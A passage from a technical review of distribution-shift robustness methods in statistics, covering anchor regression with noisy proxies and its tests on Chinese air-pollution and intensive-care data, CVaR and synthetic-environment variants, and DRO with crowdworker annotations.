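The analyst can avoid the variance problem by specifying only a new mean for W and keeping its training covariance. The intercept is then correct even if the noise variance changes, but the method no longer prepares for a change in the spread of A. If the clinic can supply both proxies, the analyst can use the covariance between W and Z there to see how the spread of A has changed, because independent noise does not affect that covariance. The second term of the loss then becomes d_Wᵀ(Cov_new(W, Z) − Cov(W, Z))d_Z, where d_W is the slope d above, d_Z is the slope on Z with W as the instrument, and Cov_new is the covariance at the clinic. This term equals cᵀ(Σ − E[AAᵀ])c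 even if both proxies are noisier at the clinic, as long as their errors remain unrelated and their weights on A stay the same.

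## Do proxy-based estimators help on real data?

Most of the evidence for the proxy methods comes from algebra and simulations, where the assumptions hold by construction. Oberst and colleagues also tested their estimators on air-pollution records, where they reduced average error by 1 to 2 per cent compared with least squares. A much larger study of anchor regression in intensive care, which used hospital databases as labels, found gains of similar size.

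### Air pollution in five Chinese cities

The pollution study uses hourly readings of PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, from five Chinese cities. In each city, Oberst and colleagues trained predictors on three seasons and tested them on the fourth, which gives 20 scenarios. Many influences on pollution, such as heating and wind, change with the seasons, and the study used temperature as a proxy for them.

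Cross-validation chose λ from a range of 0 to 40. In 11 scenarios it chose 0, which is least squares. In the other nine it chose 40, and the average errors there were:

| Method | Mean squared error, nine scenarios | Reduction from least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.537 | – |
| Anchor regression with one proxy | 0.531 | 1.1% |
| Anchor regression with two proxies | 0.531 | 1.1% |
| Targeted anchor regression with temperature | 0.525 | 2.2% |

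The best case was Beijing with summer as the test season. The one-proxy and two-proxy methods change nothing in 11 of the 20 scenarios, so an analyst who used either method for all 20 would gain less than one would expect from the table, with an average reduction of about 0.003. The targeted estimator has no λ that could switch it off, so an analyst would need some other way to decide when to use it.

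The choice of λ = 40 is hard to explain by temperature alone. If temperature follows a sine curve over the year and summer is the test season, the second moment of temperature around the training mean is about 4.8 times as large in summer as in training. A λ of about 4 would cover that increase. If spring or autumn is the test season, the ratio is only 0.3, so least squares already covers the change. Day-to-day variation in temperature brings both ratios closer to 1. Since 40 was the largest value available, the range may have been too narrow, or the validation error may have hardly changed once λ was large.

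### Why the pollution study barely tests the second proxy

Oberst and colleagues created the proxies W and Z by adding independent artificial noise to the temperature record; they did not have two separate measurements of a seasonal factor. The noise was between 2 and 5 degrees, which gave each proxy a reliability of 0.9.

A second proxy can add very little when there is so little noise. With λ = 40, one proxy of reliability 0.9 protects against second moments up to 37 times the training value, compared with 41 times for two proxies. In the first worked example, where X and Y both equal A plus noise, the one-proxy and two-proxy coefficients are 0.974 and 0.976. Even at a second moment of 41, their errors differ by less than 0.001. The theory therefore predicts the identical averages of 0.531, but the averages would be much the same if the two-proxy correction worked poorly.

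Noisier proxies would have been a more demanding test. With a reliability of 0.1 and λ = 40, the one-proxy bound falls to 5. With these values and a second moment of 41, the error in the worked example is 2.83 with one proxy and 1.98 with two.

Because W and Z come from the same temperature record, they also share any error temperature has as a measure of the real seasonal factor. Their covariance is the variance of temperature, so the two-proxy method can at best reproduce anchor regression with temperature itself. If temperature has a reliability of 0.5 for the seasonal factor, then at λ = 40 one noisy copy of temperature gives a bound of 19 and two copies give 21, compared with 41 if the factor itself were recorded. The added errors are independent by construction, so the study can't show how often real proxies have independent errors.

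The targeted estimator had the largest average gain, but Oberst and colleagues gave it the mean and variance for the test season, which the other methods lacked. This is fairly realistic for temperature, since past weather records predict the average summer temperature well, but a hospital would rarely have such a good forecast of smoking or income at a new clinic. The result shows how much an accurate target can help in these nine scenarios, but not how much of the gain would remain if the target had to be forecast in advance.

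The test is also artificial because a city's forecaster would normally have pollution readings from earlier summers and could train on them. The forecaster would also know the temperature when predicting and could use it as an ordinary predictor, whereas the methods are mainly intended for cases where neither A nor its proxies are available in deployment.

In the study, the estimators ran on real records and gave small average gains when cross-validation selected a penalty. An average difference of 0.006 over nine scenarios from five cities is weak evidence about other problems, especially because scenarios from the same city share training data. The public code from clinicalml includes the pollution experiment, so other researchers could repeat it with much noisier proxies.

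### The intensive-care study

Earlier studies of intensive-care data often found that methods designed for unseen hospitals did little better than simple baselines. Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression on this problem with about 10 million observations. Their nine databases differ in size and in the patients they cover:

| Database | Patients covered | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 hospitals across the United States | 188,257 |
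| MIMIC-IV | One Boston hospital, 2008–2022 | 93,679 |
| MIMIC-III (part) | The same Boston hospital, 2001–2008 | 34,154 |
| HiRID | One centre in Switzerland | 33,586 |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 27,115 |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 22,897 |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 28,150 |
| PICdb | A children's hospital in China | 13,516 |
| Zigong | Patients with suspected infection at a hospital in China | 2,583 |

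Before testing, Londschien and colleagues singled out the last three databases as the most different from the rest. In the main tests, they trained on the other six databases to predict for these three, and when they tested on one of the six, they trained on the remaining five.

The study has four prediction tasks: circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, log blood lactate 4 hours ahead, and log blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. Each task has between 100 and 200 predictors, built from vital signs, laboratory results and treatments.

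### What the database labels stand in for

In the main tests, the anchor was the name of the database. Like the hospital codes discussed earlier, the name is a noisy proxy for differences that might affect the data. Hospitals use different equipment and software, follow different treatment policies and admit different patients, and some record certain variables much less often.

Londschien and colleagues do not estimate the label's reliability, correct λ for it, or combine two labels to cancel this noise. Their results therefore show how well an uncorrected label works in practice, but not whether the corrections of Oberst and colleagues would improve on it.

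The label also carries limited information about what differs between databases. Berarducci and colleagues point out that, with two environments, a binary label gives anchor regression only one restriction as the penalty grows without bound, too few to determine two causal coefficients. Six databases give at most five restrictions, while the intensive-care models have 100 or more coefficients. A very heavy penalty can therefore equalise average errors across the training databases without determining the predictors' causal effects.

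When the label is the patient identifier, as in one of the lactate tests described earlier, each group has few readings. The core databases contain about 1.14 million lactate samples from 137,000 patients, or roughly eight per patient. Londschien shows that when every group has n observations, chance errors in the group averages keep the effective value of 1 + λ below n, however large a λ the analyst chooses. If each patient had eight readings with unrelated errors, the effective λ could not exceed 7. This is only a rough guide, because successive readings from one patient are related.

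### Anchor boosting

A linear model may miss important interactions between clinical measurements, so Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which applies the anchor loss to gradient-boosted decision trees. Boosting builds a predictor from many small trees, each correcting some of the remaining error, and anchor boosting changes the error that each tree corrects.

The algorithm starts by predicting the overall average for everyone. It then calculates a target for each observation:

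residual + λ × (average residual in the same database)

The algorithm fits a small tree to these targets using the predictors, then sets the value at each leaf to minimise the anchor loss. It adds a fraction of the tree's prediction, typically a tenth, to the running total and repeats. The main models use 1,000 trees. If a database has a positive average residual, the extra term pushes the next tree towards higher predictions for observations like those in that database.

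Choosing the endpoint values exactly affected convergence. An earlier version used the average target at each endpoint instead and failed to converge once λ reached about 49, even with very small steps. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method uses a probit model, which turns a score into a probability, and penalises the average gradient of the log-likelihood instead of the average residual.

The theorem that links λ to a worst case applies only to linear models, so anchor boosting has no such guarantee. For trees, λ is a tuning parameter, and Londschien and colleagues expect it to behave similarly but cannot prove that it does.

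### The size of the gains

The table gives the approximate improvements over the same methods with λ = 0, as achieved with a well-chosen λ:

| Outcome and method | Databases | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, linear | Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital | 1–3% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, boosting | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and Chicago | About 1% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, boosting | Children's hospital | About 3% lower squared error |
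| Kidney injury, boosting | Some of the databases | About 1% better AuPRC |
| Kidney injury, boosting | Children's hospital | About 4% better AuPRC |

AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model picks out rare events. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty tended to help on some databases, often those identified in advance as most different. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not uniformly positive.

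Percentages make it hard to judge whether these gains matter. The error varies much more between databases than between values of λ, because outcomes are harder to predict for some patient groups than for others. A large error may therefore come from noisy outcomes rather than a large shift. To put the gains on a common scale, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the target database a new model would need in order to match the model trained elsewhere. They drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, trained a model on each sample alone, and took the median performance over 20 repetitions.

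Some gains that were small as percentages look more valuable on this scale. For creatinine, a good choice of λ roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match boosting on MIMIC-III, and to match linear anchor regression on eICU, Salzburg and Zigong. The linear method's gains on eICU and MIMIC-III had looked minor as percentages.

The children's hospital shows the opposite pattern. It had the largest percentage gain, but a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients could match the anchor models, and the penalty raised that number relatively little. Londschien and colleagues conclude that anchor methods help most on the most dissimilar databases. The percentage gains support this, but the patient numbers give weaker support for it at the children's hospital, the most dissimilar database.

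### Choosing λ before seeing the new hospital

These gains require a good value of λ, but cross-validation across the training databases usually chose a value of 3 or less. When databases differ in their averages, λ = 3 covers shifts of up to two standard deviations of those averages.

The creatinine data suggest how far short cross-validation can fall. The average log creatinine ranges from 0.12 to 0.27 in the six core databases but is −0.38 at the children's hospital, which is below the mean of the six averages by about ten times their standard deviation. If a single shifting factor caused all these differences, λ would have to be about 100 to cover the children's hospital. The differences surely have several causes, but cross-validation among databases that mostly cover adults cannot anticipate a shift this large.

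At least in these data, knowing the size of the shift was not enough to choose λ, although the linear theory suggests setting λ from the expected shift size. The best λ also depended on the penalty on coefficient size that models with many predictors usually need. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times stronger, the best value of 1 + λ fell by a factor of about ten. They know of no earlier work that observed or explained this pattern.

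### Adding patients from the target hospital

A small amount of data from the target hospital helps with both problems, since the analyst can use it to choose λ and to refit the model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues minimise the squared error on the local patients plus a penalty for moving away from the coefficients learned elsewhere. For boosted trees, they keep each tree's splits and move its leaf values towards those that fit the local patients. They choose λ and the strength of the adjustment by cross-validation on the local patients.

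The best strategy depends on the number of local patients. With very few, refitting the external model adds more noise than information, so the model does best unchanged. With more patients, the refitted model does best, until there are enough that a model trained only on local patients performs as well and the external data add nothing.

The crossover points vary by outcome and database. With boosted trees, and for the core databases other than Salzburg, the external data were equivalent to data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped being useful once around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, they were equivalent to data from only about 100 local patients. A foundation model that Burger and colleagues trained on intensive-care data gave a similar benefit, equivalent to data from several thousand local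 patients.

These figures measure the combined value of the external data and the anchor penalty, so they do not show how quickly the penalty's own contribution fades. But they suggest that a hospital that can follow up some of its own patients may gain more from collecting a few hundred outcomes than from refining λ, especially if its patients differ greatly from those in the training data.

### Later tests

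*Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (2024) lists the proxy and targeted estimators among the extensions of anchor regression. It mentions applications including air-quality prediction and the detection and attribution of climate change, which means separating the effect of human activity from natural variation. More recently, Londschien illustrated the version for rare shifts on New York City taxi data.

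Three arXiv searches and one web search on 4 December 2026 found no later test of the two-proxy method on real data with independently measured proxies, though four searches could easily have missed one.

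## What protection is possible when the proxies miss part of the shift?

In the intensive-care study, the database labels carried little information about what would change at the children's hospital. Any proxy can miss part of the shift. A hospital that uses reported income as its proxy may find that the new clinic also differs in air quality, which income doesn't reflect.

The guarantee for a noisy proxy shows what happens in each direction of A, meaning each weighted sum uᵀA of its components. It covers interventions ν with

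E[(uᵀν)²] ≤ uᵀE[AAᵀ]u + λ·uᵀΩu

where Ω is the part of A's covariance that the proxy predicts.

| Direction of A | First term | Second term | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in training and shows in the proxy | Positive | Positive | Grows with λ |
| Varied in training but left no trace in the proxy | Positive | Zero | Same as least squares, whatever λ is |
| Did not vary in training | Zero | Zero | None |

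### Factors that varied but left no trace

When a factor leaves no trace in the proxy, the guarantee stays at the level of least squares, but the error under a larger shift can be worse than that of least squares. Let A₁ be access to care and A₂ air quality, uncorrelated with each other, and let

X = A₁ + A₂ + ε_X and Y = A₁ + ε_Y

with all variances equal to 1. The hospital has a perfect proxy for A₁ and none for A₂. With λ = 5:

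| Method | b | Error in training | A₁ rises to 6 | A₂ rises to 6 | Both rise to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.89 | 2.22 | 4.44 |
| Proxy for A₁ only | 0.75 | 2.19 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 5.31 |
| Both recorded | 0.46 | 1.72 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 4.23 |

To follow A₁ more closely, the method relies more on X, which also makes the prediction more sensitive to A₂. If the change at the clinic is in air quality, the method's error is more than twice that of least squares. The hospital can't detect this from its data, because A₂ looks exactly like extra noise in X. It needs a proxy that responds to air quality, since a second proxy for A₁ would only cancel noise in the measurement of A₁.

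If the two factors are correlated, the proxy for A₁ also predicts part of A₂, but this gives extra protection against shifts in A₂ only when A₁ shifts too. With a correlation of 0.5 and λ = 5, the robustness set contains fixed shifts of up to 1.5 in A₂, but the largest of these requires A₁ to move by 2 at the same time. If A₂ moves alone, the limit is 0.87, the same as for least squares.

### Factors that did not vary in training

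Air quality may also have been the same for every patient in the training data. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang work out how well any predictor can do if such a factor changes in deployment. They use a narrower model than anchor regression:

X = A + η and Y = b\*ᵀX + ξ

Here A has one component for each measurement and shifts the measurements directly. The vector b\* contains the causal coefficients of X on Y. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. But A cannot directly affect Y or the confounders, so the model excludes factors such as smoking.

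The training data come from several labelled environments, including a reference environment where A is zero. If no such environment exists, the analyst uses another environment as the reference and measures the others' shifts relative to it. The difference in E[XY] between another environment and the reference equals E[AAᵀ]b\*. This difference identifies b\* only along the directions in which A moved.

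Suppose a measurement X₂ never shifts in training, has variance 1, is uncorrelated with the other measurements and has a covariance of 0.5 with Y. Its causal coefficient could be 0.5 with no confounding, or −1 with a confounder that adds 1.5 to the covariance. Both models fit the training means and covariances equally well, but a shift in X₂ would change Y differently under each. A shift with second moment τ adds τ·(b₂\* − b₂)² to the error, where b₂\* is the causal coefficient and b₂ is the predictor's.

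Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over every model that fits. This is infinite unless the analyst limits the causal coefficients, so they assume that the length of b\* is at most C. If the part of b\* that the data identify has length ‖b_seen‖, the rest has length at most

D = √(C² − ‖b_seen‖²)

For example, if C = 1.25 and the identified part has length 0.75, then D = 1. If the second moment of A may reach τ in the new directions, the worst-case error of a predictor b is

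anchor regression loss(b) + τ·(D + ‖b_new‖)²

where b_new is the part of b that lies in the new directions. The two lengths add up because the least favourable causal coefficients point the opposite way from b. With τ = 4, D = 1 and ‖b_new‖ = 0.5, the extra term is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Setting b_new to zero reduces it to 4, and no predictor can reduce it further.

Setting b_new to zero also gives up whatever X₂ contributed to the prediction. If the anchor regression loss is 1 without X₂, it is 1 − b₂ + b₂² with it, and the worst-case errors are:

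| Strength τ of the new shift | Least squares or anchor regression (b₂ = 0.5) | Ignoring X₂ | Lowest achievable | Best b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ignoring X₂ becomes optimal once τ·D reaches the training covariance of X₂ and Y, which happens at τ = 0.5 in this example. The general theorem gives a threshold above which ignoring the new directions is guaranteed to be optimal, but that threshold is 1 here, which is higher than necessary.

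Anchor regression does no better than least squares in the table because A never moved X₂ in training, so the penalty has no effect on b₂ for any λ. When the measurements are correlated, λ changes b_new somewhat, so the two methods' errors grow at different rates. But under large new shifts, both still grow faster than the best achievable error unless b_new is zero. For very small new shifts, anchor regression is close to optimal.

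The worst case can also be too pessimistic. If the causal coefficient of X₂ is 0.5, least squares keeps its error of 0.75 however far X₂ shifts, while ignoring X₂ gives an error of 2.00 at τ = 4. An analyst can't determine from the data which model is true or what C should be. Choosing a large C gives up accuracy in the benign case to protect against the adverse one.

To compute the predictor, the analyst first estimates the seen directions from differences in means and covariances between environments. The analyst then uses anchor regression with a very heavy penalty to estimate the causal coefficients along those directions. Finally, the analyst chooses C and τ and minimises the worst-case error.

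### Tests on simulated data and gene expression

Kostin and colleagues simulated 15 measurements in a reference environment and in six others, each with a shift of length 1 in a random direction, which left nine directions unseen. When the test shifts followed the seen directions, the errors of anchor regression and of their new method levelled off as the shift grew, while the error of least squares rose steadily. When the shifts also included two unseen directions, all three errors rose steadily, but the new method's error rose much more slowly and stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

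The simulation gave the methods the true shift strengths and set the unseen causal coefficients to point against the least squares fit. It therefore confirms the algebra in the adverse case but can't show how common that case is.

The gene-expression experiment is more informative about that. It uses single-cell data in which researchers suppressed, or knocked down, one gene at a time. Each of 28 genes served as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as measurements. The training data combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three measured genes was knocked down. The test data mixed new cells from that knockdown with cells from the other two knockdowns, and the share from the other two was 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The three choices of training knockdown and four test mixtures give 12 configurations for each outcome gene.

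The published results are plots of the average error against the strength of the shift:

- With no unseen knockdowns in the test data, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients) is a related method that also learns from changes in variance between environments.
- With any share of unseen knockdowns, both did worse than least squares, and their disadvantage relative to the new method grew with that share.
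- The new method's error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

On these data, protecting against the wrong shift was worse than not protecting. Knockdowns suit the model because they act on a measured gene rather than on the outcome directly. The experiment used fixed settings (λ = 49 for the seen shifts and D = 1), so it doesn't show how well an analyst could choose them.

### Shifts that are rare in the training data

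The 20 knockdown cells are about 0.2 per cent of each training set, so they have little effect on the usual anchor penalty. If the penalty weights environments by their number of cells, even λ = 49 protects against only about 0.3 times the shift seen in those 20 cells.

Londschien's method for rare shifts is called CVaR anchor regression, after conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average over the worst share α of cases. The loss is

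E[(R(b) − E[R(b) | A])²] + (1 + λ)·CVaR_α(E[R(b) | A]²)

The first term is the variation in the residual within environments. The second averages the squared mean residual over the worst-affected share α of the data. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary anchor regression.

For every b, this loss equals the largest mean squared error under any intervention ν that satisfies

E[ννᵀ] ⪯ (1 + λ)·E_q[AAᵀ]

for some reweighting q of the training data that multiplies no record's weight by more than 1/α. For a fixed q the original proof applies unchanged, and the tail average then selects the worst q. If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the robustness set contains every shift seen in training, even at λ = 0. For the knockdown cells, that would require an α of about 0.0018.

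The earlier example of rare shifts, which ordinary anchor regression covers only at λ = 9 or more, shows what this gains. Londschien lets

X₁ = A₁ + H₁ + ε₁, X₂ = A₂ + H₂ + ε₂ and Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y

In 90 per cent of the data A₁ is ±1 and A₂ is zero, and in the other 10 per cent A₁ is zero and A₂ is ±3. All noise and hidden variables have variance 1, except that ε_Y has variance 2 in the common environments. Working the equations through gives:

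| Method | b₁ | b₂ | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, λ = 0 and α = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

In the rare environments, ordinary anchor regression reaches its lowest error, 2.69, at λ = 4. The CVaR version has lower error than both settings in both kinds of environment, because it reduces the reliance on X₂ without also reducing the reliance on X₁.

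A simpler approach is to minimise the largest total error in any environment. Here that gives coefficients of 0.34 and 0.35, almost the same as least squares. The common environments have noisier outcomes and therefore larger errors, so the largest error doesn't reflect the rare shift. CVaR anchor regression avoids this by applying the tail average only to the mean residuals.

Using the tail average reduces precision. If the shifts are Gaussian, it only rescales the penalty (by about 4.4 for α = 0.1), so ordinary anchor regression can give the same predictor with less sampling error. In small environments, chance also inflates the squared mean residual, and the tail average may include an environment for that reason alone. In Londschien's three simulated examples, a smaller α consistently lowered the error with at least 1,000 observations, but with fewer it could raise the error in one of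 them.

Londschien assumes that A is recorded, and noise in a proxy weakens this method too. Suppose a single factor equals ±3 for 10 per cent of patients and 0 for the rest. With λ = 0 and α = 0.1, the method protects against fixed shifts of up to 3 if the factor itself is recorded. With a proxy that has Gaussian noise and a reliability of 0.5, it protects only up to about 1.8, by the same kind of calculation as for ordinary anchor regression. Least squares protects against shifts of up to 0.95.

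Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The models were trained on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and tested on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and λ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while keeping the overall error similar. This held for linear models, boosted trees and a neural network, although the guarantee covers only the linear model. These results are also presented as plots, and the comparison matched models on their overall error in the test data, which an analyst would not have in advance.

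### Weak anchors and synthetic environments

A shift variable can also vary often but have little effect. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, simulate this with one causal measurement X₁ and one measurement X₂ that the outcome influences:

Y = 2X₁ + ε_Y and X₂ = 0.5Y + 0.3A + ε₂

A takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variance of X₂. The causal coefficients are 2 and 0. In the test data, the effect of Y on X₂ changes sign or becomes stronger, in one case with noisier measurement of X₂. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

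| Method | Worst-case error | Distance from the causal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, without A | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| Synthetic environments, within each value of A | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal coefficients | 4.01 | 0 |

With unlimited data, anchor regression could come closer, with a distance near the published 0.370 at a λ of about 70 and 0.04 at λ = 1,000. A weak anchor therefore needs a very heavy penalty, which in a finite sample also magnifies chance correlations between A and the noise. The test also falls outside anchor regression's guarantee because it sets A to zero and changes the equation for X₂. A method does well on it by finding the causal coefficients rather than by protecting against shifts in A.

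The method of Yang and colleagues needs no shift variable. It assumes that Y = g(X) + ε, where g is the causal function and the noise ε is independent of g(X). The causal predictor's average squared error is then the same for high and low predictions, which need not hold for other predictors. For each threshold, the method treats the records with predictions below it as a synthetic environment and compares their average squared error with the overall average. The penalty combines the squared differences over all thresholds, and λ sets its weight.

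Two conditions limit the method:

- **Other predictors may pass the same check.** To recover the causal function, Yang and colleagues assume that the output of every predictor that passes is uncorrelated with ε. Hidden confounding can violate this assumption, and data from a single environment can't test it.
- **The data must not be jointly Gaussian.** If they are, least squares passes the check, so the method returns least squares at every λ. The simulation avoids this by drawing the noise from two separate clusters.

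At a finite λ, the method protects against changes in how common high and low predictions are, provided that the distribution of Y given X stays the same. A change in smoking alters that distribution, so this guarantee does not cover the hospital's problem. The causal function would not always help either. In the first worked example, it ignored X and had the largest error whenever A varied more than in training.

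Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on single-cell data, predicting the expression of one gene from nine others. They varied the number of knockdown environments in the training data and tested on 50 knockdowns of other genes. The table gives the worst error across those 50, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data:

| Training knockdowns | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG and synthetic environments combined |
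|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Anchor regression and DRIG generally improve as the training data include more kinds of shift. With five or more knockdowns, DRIG has a lower error than synthetic environments alone. The new penalty helps most when the training data contain few or no recorded shifts, which is also when a hospital's proxies are least useful.

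These figures are optimistic because each method used the settings that gave the lowest error on the test data, a practice called oracle tuning. The simulation with the weak anchor used it too. With no training knockdowns, the best λ in every draw was the largest value tried, and Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ from training data. Following earlier work, they tested on the 50 knockdowns where least squares, fitted to untreated cells, had the largest errors. This probably exaggerates the advantage of every other method over least squares.

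## Can human annotations stand in for unrecorded variables?

Even if a hospital recorded neither smoking nor a proxy for it, its doctors may be able to guess who smoked, for example when an underweight patient has heart disease. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, introduced a way to use such guesses. People annotate each training example with a factor missing from the data, and the analyst trains the model to perform well on the worst-case subpopulation defined by those factors. In two experiments with crowdworkers, the annotations gave about half the accuracy gain that the true factor would have given.

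### Two hidden groups whose shares change

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model that minimises the largest expected loss over a stated set of populations. Anchor regression is one instance, in which interventions on the anchor variable A define the set. Srivastava and colleagues instead build the set from subpopulations of the training data.

Their simulation provides a small example. A model predicts a health outcome Y from a patient's own report X₁ and a clinical measurement X₂:

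X₁ = A·Y and X₂ = Y + ε

Patients report truthfully if A = 1 and report the opposite of the truth if A = −1. Let Y have variance 2 and ε have variance 4. In training, 5 per cent of patients misreport, compared with 80 per cent at the clinic, which treats mainly adolescents.

The analyst guards against every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training data. At α = 0.2, misreporting patients can form at most a quarter of such a subpopulation, and at α = 0.1 they can form half. If only their share can change, the best coefficients are:

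| Method | Coefficient on X₁ | Coefficient on X₂ | Error, truthful patients | Error, misreporting patients | Error in training | Error at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 0.35 | 4.85 |
| DRO, α = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| DRO, α = 0.1 or less | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Least squares relies on the patients' reports because they are nearly always right in the training data. When half the patients may misreport, the reports are uninformative, so the robust model does not use them.

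### The objective and its assumptions

With an unrecorded variable A, the objective of Srivastava and colleagues is to choose the predictor that minimises

max over Q of E_Q[E[loss | X, A]]

Here Q is any subpopulation, selected by X and A, that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data. The inner expectation averages over the outcomes of people with the same X and A. The outer part is the tail average that Londschien applies to squared mean residuals, but here it is applied to the whole loss, including the noise in the outcomes.

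If Q could select examples by both X and Y, the worst case would consist of the examples that the model gets wrong. Selecting only by X would mean assuming that the relation between X and Y never changes, which is false when smoking or misreporting becomes more common.

The guarantee therefore requires that Y have the same distribution given X and A in training and deployment. Once X and A are known, a patient's site must provide no further information about Y. A clinic that also treats heart disease better than the hospital would violate this requirement. The deployment population must also make up at least a fraction α of the training data.

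### What the annotators have to supply

As with a proxy, the hospital needs annotations only for training. Among patients who share X and Y, the annotations, W, need only have the same distribution as A, and they don't have to match each patient's true A. If 30 per cent of the patients with a given set of measurements and a given outcome smoke, the annotators can label any 30 per cent of those patients as smokers. This is enough because matching the proportion in every such group gives X, Y and W the same joint distribution as X, Y and A.

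Errors in such annotations depend on the outcome, and the same kind of dependence made reported income a harmful proxy when illness lowered it. Annotations could still replace A in anchor regression without any loss of protection if they had the same joint distribution with X and Y as A does, because the anchor loss depends only on that distribution. But an annotator who sees only the patient's file adds no new measurement of the patient. The annotation reflects the annotator's beliefs about how smoking relates to X and Y, which the hospital cannot confirm from its data.

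Annotators must see the outcome as well as the measurements. In the example, X₁ and Y together reveal A exactly, while a guess based on X alone adds no information beyond X. Srivastava and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated patients. They varied the share who misreport from 5 to 80 per cent in training and set it at 80 per cent in testing. When they drew A from its true distribution given X and Y, their method relied more on the clinical measurement than least squares did, and it had a lower test error over a wide range of training shares. When they drew A without using Y, robustness did not improve.

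### The estimation procedure

Few records share exactly the same X and A, which makes the inner average hard to estimate. If every record forms its own group, each group's average loss is that record's loss, and the worst case again consists of the model's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with X and A.

They first turn the written annotations into distances. The program Sent2Vec represents each annotation as a vector, with similar sentences close together. The distance between two training examples is the cosine distance between their vectors, averaged over two annotations per example. This distance does not measure how noisy the annotations are.

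The estimator may then move loss from one record to another, with a penalty of a constant L times the distance between them in X and in the annotations. It discards loss below a cutoff, takes the root mean square of what remains and scales it by 1/α. The worst-case estimate is this value plus the transfer penalties and the cutoff, with transfers and cutoff chosen to minimise the total. The analyst fits the predictor by minimising this estimate. An isolated large loss adds little to it because the penalty for moving that loss to neighbouring records is small. Spreading out large losses from a cluster of similar records carries a large penalty, so the predictor has to improve on those records.

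The root mean square makes the estimator more conservative than the objective. If the smoothness restriction does not bind, the estimator covers subpopulations down to a share of α², which is 4 per cent at the α = 0.2 used in all the experiments. The estimator's error also shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/d) for n records in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions would take about 1,000 times as many records.

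### How annotation noise enters the bound

Srivastava and colleagues measure annotation noise by the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the annotation and the distribution of A, among records with the same X and Y. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let D be its average over the training data. If W and A are on the same scale and the loss lies between 0 and M, training on W gives a worst-case loss that exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

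2·L·M·D/α

For a yes-or-no factor coded as 1 and 0, D is the average gap between the annotated and true probabilities. If 30 per cent of a group smoke but the annotators give everyone the most likely answer, "non-smoker", the gap for that group is 0.3. Annotators' answers should therefore vary as much as the factor does.

The bound is loose. At the values used in the crowdworker experiments, L = 1 and α = 0.2, it exceeds M once D passes 0.1, and so guarantees nothing beyond that point. An analyst also cannot calculate D without knowing A, just as they cannot calculate the reliability ρ of a single proxy without it.

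When the annotations are sentences and A is, say, an angle, the general bound has another term for distortion, which is small if examples with similar values of A receive similar descriptions. To limit both kinds of error, Srivastava and colleagues had each worker annotate many examples, which reduces variation in phrasing, and averaged several annotations of each example.

### Crowdworkers on digits and police stops

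The first experiment used 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. In training, each image had a 10 per cent chance of being upside down and a 10 per cent chance of being partly covered, while every test image was upside down. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an image with its correct digit and answered "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" in their own words. They did not know which transformations were possible.

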